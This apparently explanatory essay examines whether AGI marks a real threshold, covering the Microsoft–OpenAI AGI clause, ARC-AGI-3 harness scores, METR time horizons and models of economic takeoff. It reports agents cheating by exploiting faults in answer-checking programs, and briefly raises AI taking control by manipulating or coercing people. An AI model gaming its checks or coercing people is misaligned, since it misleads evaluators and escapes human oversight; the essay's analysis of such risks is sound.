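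It could still be hard to tell when AI has become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research and robots are everywhere, but nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. She also says that precautions shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency, because AI systems might take control while they still need people, by manipulating or coercing them into keeping the power on.

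At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She also denied that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, was AGI, partly because it couldn't run a profitable vending machine. She suspected that many people who thought AGI had already arrived would consider her forecast absolutely crazy. If she is right, people who seemed to be talking about the same thing when they said "AGI" disagreed greatly.

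Moral status is the hardest of the four milestones to use, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Testing an AI's abilities wouldn't settle whether anyone owes it moral consideration. Moral status is therefore a poor trigger for a law or a contract, but that doesn't make the question unimportant.

#### Why a new word may not help

Toner also suggests "superintelligence" for AI that is far smarter than people in most or all ways. She accepts that this term is also fuzzy, but thinks such AI is still far enough away for the term to be a useful direction to point in. However, on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that requires US federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infobae points out that the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law, which covers machine-based systems that make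 predictions, recommendations or decisions. The order allowed 60 days for someone to propose a new legal definition. The day after Trump signed it, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The order did not make any AI system more capable. A more specific milestone is harder to dilute in this way, because a company can call its model superintelligent much more easily than it can claim the model would survive if every human died.

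### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

After Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, their agreement for years included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to natlikethat, only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened.

The companies therefore needed to know what counted as AGI, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was little help. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could apply that definition without first putting the system to work.

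OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with a dollar figure, whether a system is able to earn that much is a forecast until the money arrives, and the two companies would have had opposite reasons to make it high or low.

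Profit also measures something different from general intelligence. A popular chatbot with enough advertising could conceivably earn $100 billion without being able to do most people's jobs. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the company could have built a highly capable system and waited years to show that the system met the test.

In October 2025 the companies tried another approach, under which a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, although some payments would have come later. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 in either case.

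A panel is a sensible way to handle a vague term. Similarly, a jury can settle whether a driver was careless without making the boundary of carelessness any sharper. But the experts would still have needed to agree on what to look for, and the companies changed their agreement again before the panel had a real test.

OpenAI had already begun to avoid such terms elsewhere. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the company, but $35 billion of that would come later and could depend on a milestone left blank in the public filing. Some reporters guessed that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire sees a sign that it wasn't in Altman's remark that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". But the remark doesn't quite rule out AGI, since this milestone would trigger a payment, not stop one.

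The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so Willison had to infer from that phrase that the clause had ended, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase only "an apparent reference" to it. In September, Brockman removed most of the remaining doubt when he told reporters at a briefing that no contract depended on the term any longer. He also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

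This history counts against the literal claim that declaring AGI has no implications for businesses. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that in May 2025, a declaration could have led Microsoft to lose valuable rights. From October, a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's claim to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. But the companies created these consequences by contract, so the clause is weak evidence against the deeper claim that no level of ability transforms the economy by itself.

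The end of the clause also does not prove that AGI has no threshold. natlikethat presents it as part of the industry's retreat from the promise of a single decisive moment, but there is a simpler commercial explanation. Microsoft said that both companies wanted flexibility and certainty, and OpenAI gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud providers. Companies might well prefer a date to a test they could dispute, even if scientists agreed on what AGI was.

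The new terms made it much easier for OpenAI to claim AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare AGI early, but it would also have had to persuade independent experts, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to object. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, he no longer needed to persuade anyone, and his statement didn't change what either company owed the other.

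## Can a benchmark score show that a threshold has been crossed?

A benchmark score depends on the scoring rule and the harness as well as the model, and some scoring rules make steady progress look like a leap. Still, anyone can look up a score, and Microsoft and OpenAI might not have needed a panel of experts if they had agreed on a benchmark and a pass mark. OpenAI cited several scores when it released GPT-6 Astra and its president said that AGI was here.

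### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an agent books business trips. Each trip takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the booking. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, its chance of getting all 50 right is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

An agent that gets each step of a 50-step booking right 99% of the time has a 0.99^50, or about 60%, chance of completing the booking. At 90% per step, the chance is about 0.5%. Making each step a tenth more reliable therefore lets the agent complete more than a hundred times as many bookings.

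Now suppose that engineers halve the agent's error rate every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Trips booked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 73% |

Someone who tested the agent in the first two years would probably have dismissed it, and might have called year 5 a breakthrough, although the engineers made the same proportional progress every year. The calculation underestimates how well real agents do, because they often notice and correct their mistakes.

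This effect was central to a debate about language models in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues had listed "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric. A marker who requires every digit of a sum to be right gives no credit to a model that gets three digits out of four. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. The team also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

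Wei answered that partial credit often doesn't matter, since a nearly correct sum isn't useful. He was right about usefulness, but that doesn't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model. A later paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) is a stronger challenge to Schaeffer. They compared models by training loss instead of size and found that performance on some tests was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother metrics. So some jumps are probably more than artefacts of the metric, though all of these experiments used models that are now old and small.

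The right metric depends on the question. The change from 0.5% to 60% is a real improvement for a traveller, because a booking that is 49/50 correct is useless, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether AI has started to improve in a new way.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 made 2026 look more like a leap than any other benchmark did. It is a set of 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135, while the best AI model at the launch in March scored 0.37%. In September, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

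The scoring rule explains some of the apparent suddenness. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI gets 1%. At 50 actions it gets 4%, and at 20 it gets 25%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, up to a limit of 100%, so the same proportional improvement adds more points when the AI's score is already higher.

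#### What each harness measures

The two scores come from different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, while the 99.9% run in the adapter cost about $19,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness.

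The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so ARC Prize uses it to compare models. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

People mixed up the two almost immediately. According to TNW, people shared a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, but the older model had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

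OpenAI had already shown how much the harness could affect a score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes GPT-5.6 Sol working out each game afresh on every turn. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With the same model, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output to about a sixth.

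A fairer comparison of the two models looks like this:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harness, hidden games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Reasoning kept between requests | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% (hidden games) |

Astra looks eight times better than its predecessor in the top row, and between two and three times better in the bottom row. The bottom row is only approximate, because the two models played different games. But the improvement is large in both rows, so the harness doesn't account for all of it.

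It's not obvious which harness is fairer. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That is reasonable, since a person could play with only a notepad. But a person also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, which the Standard harness prevents the model from doing. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepts the extra settings as long as testers clearly report them and the cost.

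A harness that gives a model memory is different from one that contains the solution. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about any game. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% in the Strands harness. That claim is harder to judge, and ARC Prize's own figure for the model is 30.16%.

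#### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it kept to this position in September. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games cover a small part of that. Their rules never change at random and each game has a definite goal, neither of which is true of much of real life.

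It still called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the leading models can do. Before the launch, its researchers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. Instead, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a lower standard than the one used for the official score, which The Decoder describes as the second-best of ten first-time players. Even so, people who know the benchmark well made a prediction that was wrong, which is better evidence of a surprise than the score alone.

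ARC Prize also noticed that the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. If many games are similarly difficult, a modest improvement in understanding could turn many failures into near-perfect results at once. This might explain part of the rise between July and September, though nobody seems to have tested it.

#### Newer models

Scores on the benchmark no longer distinguish the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November. As of 20 November, it had no score for Gemini Neon. The list doesn't identify the harness used for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the newer scores probably come from adapters too and shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

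Scores on ARC Prize's older tests were already close to the maximum, so they changed little over the same summer. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the score on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, rose only from 92.5% to 95%, and the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 97.5% to 98.5%. A benchmark can register a leap only while it is neither far too hard nor too easy for the models being tested, and ARC-AGI-3 happened to be in that range in the summer of 2026.

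A perfect score is also weak evidence of how well a model does other work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, scored 53 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Users complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions and sometimes repeated steps in a loop.

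### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids a fixed maximum by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from two to four.
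4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. A time horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours.

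#### The required success rate

Using a 50% success rate gives a much longer time horizon than a stricter rate would. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and just over one hour for 80%. These two points determine the rest of the curve. At 90% the horizon would be under 14 minutes, and at 99% about nine seconds.

The last figure is too extreme to take literally, because a few broken tasks would be enough to distort that end of the curve. But it shows why "AI can now do two days' work" and "AI can't be trusted with an hour's work" could both be fair descriptions of the same model. An employer who can check the work cheaply might accept a 50% success rate, while one who can't might need 99%.

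#### The choice of tasks

When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for the same models changed too. The estimates for two older models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made progress look faster. METR (2026) found that the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth in horizons from about tenfold a year to about 17-fold.

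Modelling choices also affect the estimates. METR published a note by Alexander Barry on these effects in March, and a correction that month lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

#### Cheating

An agent sometimes gets a task marked as correct without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the program that checks the answer. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs. At a doubling time of 89 days, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take more than a year.

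Every way of counting a cheated run has a problem. Treating it as a failure may be too strict, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Treating it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. If agents cheat mainly on tasks that are too hard for them, leaving cheated runs out removes many of the failures and makes the measured horizon too long.

METR doesn't consider the June figures robust. It also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long, which rules out two of the three estimates. In May, the same limit meant METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". In November, METR published a report on improving its benchmarks. Until it has enough long tasks, a sudden rise in the time horizon would be hard to distinguish from a measurement problem.

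### Smoother measures

Combining many tests can reduce these problems. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. A model gets more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones, and the index can place models that took different tests on the same scale. Once models score near the maximum on one benchmark, harder ones can measure further progress.

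The leap of September 2026 barely shows on this index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates that the best available model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra was therefore at most slightly ahead of the trend, even though ARC Prize had called it a step change.

The index does show an earlier change. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. This is a kink, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress without a jump in the score itself. It is the clearest break in the series, and it came more than two years before the declarations that AGI had arrived.

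But averaging can also hide a real jump. If a model suddenly became excellent at one important thing and improved normally at everything else, the index would hardly move. The index also leaves out any ability that its benchmarks don't test, such as noticing that a research question is the wrong one.

In November 2026, OpenAI published another kind of series, the perplexity of its base models. A base model is a language model before the further training that teaches it to hold conversations and solve problems. Perplexity measures the model's error in predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

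Perplexity improves with every small increase in the probability a model gives to the right word, so it avoids the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and his co-authors criticised. It also provides information about the first stage of training that a benchmark score can't, because later training and the harness don't affect it.

That is also its main weakness as a guide to what AI can do. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games would not have changed the perplexity of its base model. If better reasoning training or a better harness produced a sudden gain, a series of base-model figures would not show it.

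### Why smooth scores don't guarantee smooth effects

Even a measure that captured every ability could improve steadily while the practical effects came suddenly. Suppose the travel agent's 50 steps were 50 words that a model had to predict correctly. Raising its typical probability for each right word from 90% to 99% would lower its perplexity on that text from about 1.11 to 1.01. This would look like a minor improvement on a graph, but an agent that almost never booked a trip would now usually book one.

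The effects on the economy could still be gradual, because users need different levels of reliability. A marketing team might accept a system whose drafts are good 60% of the time, while a hospital might need one that is right 99.9% of the time. If these requirements are spread out, a steadily improving model will satisfy a few more users each month, and the total effect will be gradual even though each user sees a sudden change. If many users need roughly the same level, a small improvement could affect them all at once. A benchmark score can't show which of these is true, because that depends on how much reliability users need.

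## What would distinguish a discontinuity from a gradual fall in costs?

Software would probably keep getting cheaper even if AGI never arrived, because programmers have been getting better tools for decades. A fall in its cost is therefore evidence of a discontinuity only if it departs from the earlier trend. The departure could be a jump, where many years of progress arrive at once, or a kink, a lasting change in the rate. A test for either is fair only if the testers write down the expected trend before seeing the new figures.

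If the cost of making a program fell by 30% every year, with no sudden drop and no change in the rate, a program that costs $100,000 to make today would cost about $2,800 in ten years.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed since the old record, so the jump is 95 years.

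AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It also calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be plainly outside it, which is a matter of judgement.

The same method works for costs. If the cost of a fixed programming task had been falling by 30% a year, each year would multiply it by 0.7. The size of a sudden fall is then the number of times one has to multiply by 0.7 to produce it:

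- The cost halves: ln(0.5) / ln(0.7) ≈ 1.9 years
- The cost falls by 99%: ln(0.01) / ln(0.7) ≈ 12.9 years

A company would notice if its software costs halved overnight, but those costs would be only about two years ahead of the trend. Even a 99% fall would barely count as a moderate jump.

These answers depend heavily on the earlier rate. If costs had been falling by only 5% a year, a sudden halving would equal 13.5 years of progress at that rate. At 30% a year, a 100-year jump would have to make the task about three quadrillion times cheaper, so we learn very little from the lack of a large jump in a fast-moving field. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped to start the boom in neural networks, but it compared AlexNet with a trend covering only two years of competition results.

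Today's AI systems raise the same difficulty. At the recent rate of improvement on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 140 points. GPT-6 Astra scored only 17 points above GPT-5. Astra's improvement looked most dramatic on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark was too new to have a long earlier trend.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that the advances in mathematics of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). That would be a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale. But mathematical progress has no agreed unit, and counting theorems will give a different answer from weighing their importance.

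### How often large jumps have happened

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in the history of technology. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Some of the results were:

| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
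| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | Under 10 years |

Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but this is roughly an upper limit, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about four of them, or 8% of the 50, would prove large and robust on closer study. Both figures cover long stretches of history, and AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of data in the average trend. These figures justify some initial scepticism about claims of a jump, but good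 measurements could easily overcome it.

#### Why the measure and the trend matter

The telegraph was a huge jump in speed only for short messages. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Similarly, AI could make small apps almost free without making it cheaper to replace a bank's payment system. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

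The choice of trend can matter just as much. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its size was about 400 years ahead of a trend of steady percentage growth. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that accelerating trend. It also lost money for years, so the jump in size didn't make it useful.

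#### Jumps from gradual improvement

Some jumps happen when a gradually improving technology becomes usable for a new purpose. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that it would have been only six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when one had the range, planes had become so much faster that the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped in a single day, although the improvement in planes behind it had taken sixteen years.

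AI agents could cause a similar jump in software. They might improve steadily for years while a company still needs a programmer to finish every project, then become reliable enough to take over whole projects. Such a jump could be predictable. Grace points out that someone watching the speeds of rockets and planes could have forecast the jump that intercontinental missiles caused. For AI, this would mean tracking how much of a real project agents can complete unaided, as well as the price of the code they write.

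### How to test for a kink

The 1987 superconductor marked a change in the rate of progress as well as a jump. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. AI Impacts found other changes in rate after the invention of printing, when the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43, and around the first jet-powered cars, when land speed records began rising by 164 miles an hour each year instead of 1.8.

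A single remarkable result could be a jump after which progress returns to its old rate, the start of a lasting acceleration, or a measurement error. Identifying a kink in the trend therefore requires several measurements on each side of the supposed change, all made in the same way.

It also needs a correction for spending. If a capabilities index rises by 5 points whenever companies double their computing power, and they go from doubling it once a year to twice a year, the index will go from rising 5 points a year to rising 10. That acceleration would be real, even though each doubling still added only 5 points. The correction matters for AI because *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. It is needed to tell whether AI itself caused the acceleration, but not to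 measure how fast AI is improving.

The start date should also come from outside the data, for example from the release of a particular agent. Testing many dates makes a false alarm more likely, as trying hundreds of changes did for Karpathy's agent. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Tests on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

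METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison period is clear and the range is suitably wide. But Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate. The change in rate appears when METR includes unreleased models, and Anthropic removed parts of the analysis from the public version.

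A kink on benchmarks might also not appear in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

### How gradual automation can have a sudden effect

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent coding, and an AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 3 hours, but the planning, testing and meetings still take 70. The whole project takes 73 hours, so it goes only 1.37 times faster.

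In general, if coding takes up a share *s* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole project is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If coding takes 30% of the project's time, even infinitely fast coding could make the project only about 1.43 times faster. But if AI can do 95% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes about 6.9 times faster.

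Now suppose that AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year:

| Year | Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 100% | 10 | 100 |

In the last column, automating the final tenth of the work makes the project about 11 times faster, a larger speedup than in the previous five years combined. The last human step matters more as AI gets faster, because the project then spends nearly all its time waiting for a person. Once that step is automated, the number of available people also no longer limits how many projects a company can run at once.

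Even so, AI Impacts' method wouldn't count year 6 as a moderate jump, which requires ten years of progress. Year 6 equals 3.7 years of progress at the rate between years 4 and 5, or about 6 years at the average rate since year 1. A change could therefore transform a company within a year and still be too small to count as a moderate jump.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the human part of the work constant, but AI can add to it. If people in the first example needed ten extra hours to check the AI's code, the project would take 83 hours and the speed-up would fall from 1.37 to 1.20. People can also remove bottlenecks without automating them, for example by cancelling a meeting or dropping an approval that no longer seems worth the wait.

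Faster coding also changes what people choose to make. A company might use the time it saves to add features, so its projects would take as long as before but produce better software. The formula measures time rather than money, so it also leaves out the cost of running the AI. The last human step may be the hardest to automate, or the law may require a person to do it, so the share in the table could stay at 90% for decades.

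The formula also treats the AI's speed as fixed. If the project is AI research, a faster project could produce a faster AI, and that feedback might cause a discontinuity of its own.

### Three views of economic growth

A discontinuity in software wouldn't necessarily change how fast the whole economy grows. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) says economists and AI insiders still disagreed widely about growth, even when they had an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views about AI.

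#### Karpathy: AGI blends into the existing curve

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI to blend into existing economic growth. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, paraphrases his view as a curve with no sharp bend, whose turning point people couldn't find even afterwards. Willison (2025) quotes passages from the same interview in which Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on several abilities that agents lacked, including retaining what they learn and using a computer. If such abilities arrive one at a time, businesses can absorb each before the next.

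This view has some historical support, since economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the spread of electricity, computers and the internet. But steady growth would be weak evidence that AGI had become part of the same trend, because growth would also stay at 2% if AI had little effect. To distinguish these two cases, an economist would have to estimate how the economy would have grown without AI.

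Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are nearly as cautious about growth, though they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Under the bottleneck formula, a huge improvement in AI might have an effect of about this size. If AI made 30% of an economy's work ten times faster, output would rise by 37%, or about two percentage points a year over 15 years. Sustained growth of 4–5% would be a kink, so it would count against Karpathy's view, but it wouldn't confirm any of the more dramatic forecasts.

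#### Christiano: a "slow" takeoff

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected very powerful AI to transform the economy before anyone built something far more powerful.

The word "slow" is misleading here, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% takes more than 23 years to double. The definition is useful because it concerns the order of events, which statisticians could check. The takeoff would be slow if growth rose to 19% for four years and then to 100%, and fast if growth went straight from 4% to 100%.

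Christiano now expects AI to improve much sooner than he once did. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was underestimating the speed of progress, and that there is very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth".

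These remarks are about AI and don't mention doublings of world output. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, there would be no time for a four-year doubling beforehand. The takeoff could still be slow by the 2018 definition if factories, power stations and laws limited growth, so that output took four years to double after superintelligence arrived and only later doubled in one year. But Christiano had expected the economy to change greatly before such powerful AI existed, and he would have been wrong about that.

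#### An abrupt break

An abrupt break could happen if AI automates AI research and improves very quickly before the rest of the economy has adjusted. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

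The growth forecasts that go with such views vary widely. Moll and Imas list forecasts of 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and doublings of the economy in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Growth of 10–15% would be extraordinary, but the economy would still take five to seven years to double.

Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* describes the AI 2040 scenario, in which growth is 50% in 2032 and then averages 100% through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Its writer accepts that superintelligence may come soon but finds these economics absurd. Even this "controlled" scenario might be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If 2033 was the first year in which output doubled, output would need to have grown by about 10% a year from 2029 to 2031 to complete a four-year doubling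 first.

### Observations that could separate these views

Five measurements would help to tell the three views apart, but each needs care. One is the price of a finished task, which should include failed attempts and checking. Suppose each attempt by an agent costs $20 to run and $30 to check, and half the attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $100. Halving the running cost would lower this to $80, while making every attempt succeed would lower it to $50.

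Output shipped should mean software that people use, since an agent can produce any amount of code that nobody needs. Human hours per product are harder to compare, because few people record how long something would have taken without AI. Mowshowitz mentions Eli Tyre, who spent 70 hours over two months building software that, by Claude Fable's own estimate, would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. If that is right, the hours fell by 99%, which would take about 13 years at a rate of 30% a year. But Tyre might never have paid $500,000, Claude Fable's estimate of the earlier cost, to have the software built.

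Demand for programmers could rise or fall. If each product takes half as many human hours but customers buy three times as many products, programmers will have 50% more work. If hours per product fall by 99%, customers would have to buy 100 times as many products to keep programmers equally busy.

The growth rate covers the whole economy, but spending on data centres can raise it before AI makes anyone more productive. According to *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026), AI investment is already contributing to US growth and is on track to make up more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028. A rise in growth that came only from building data centres would not confirm any of the three views.

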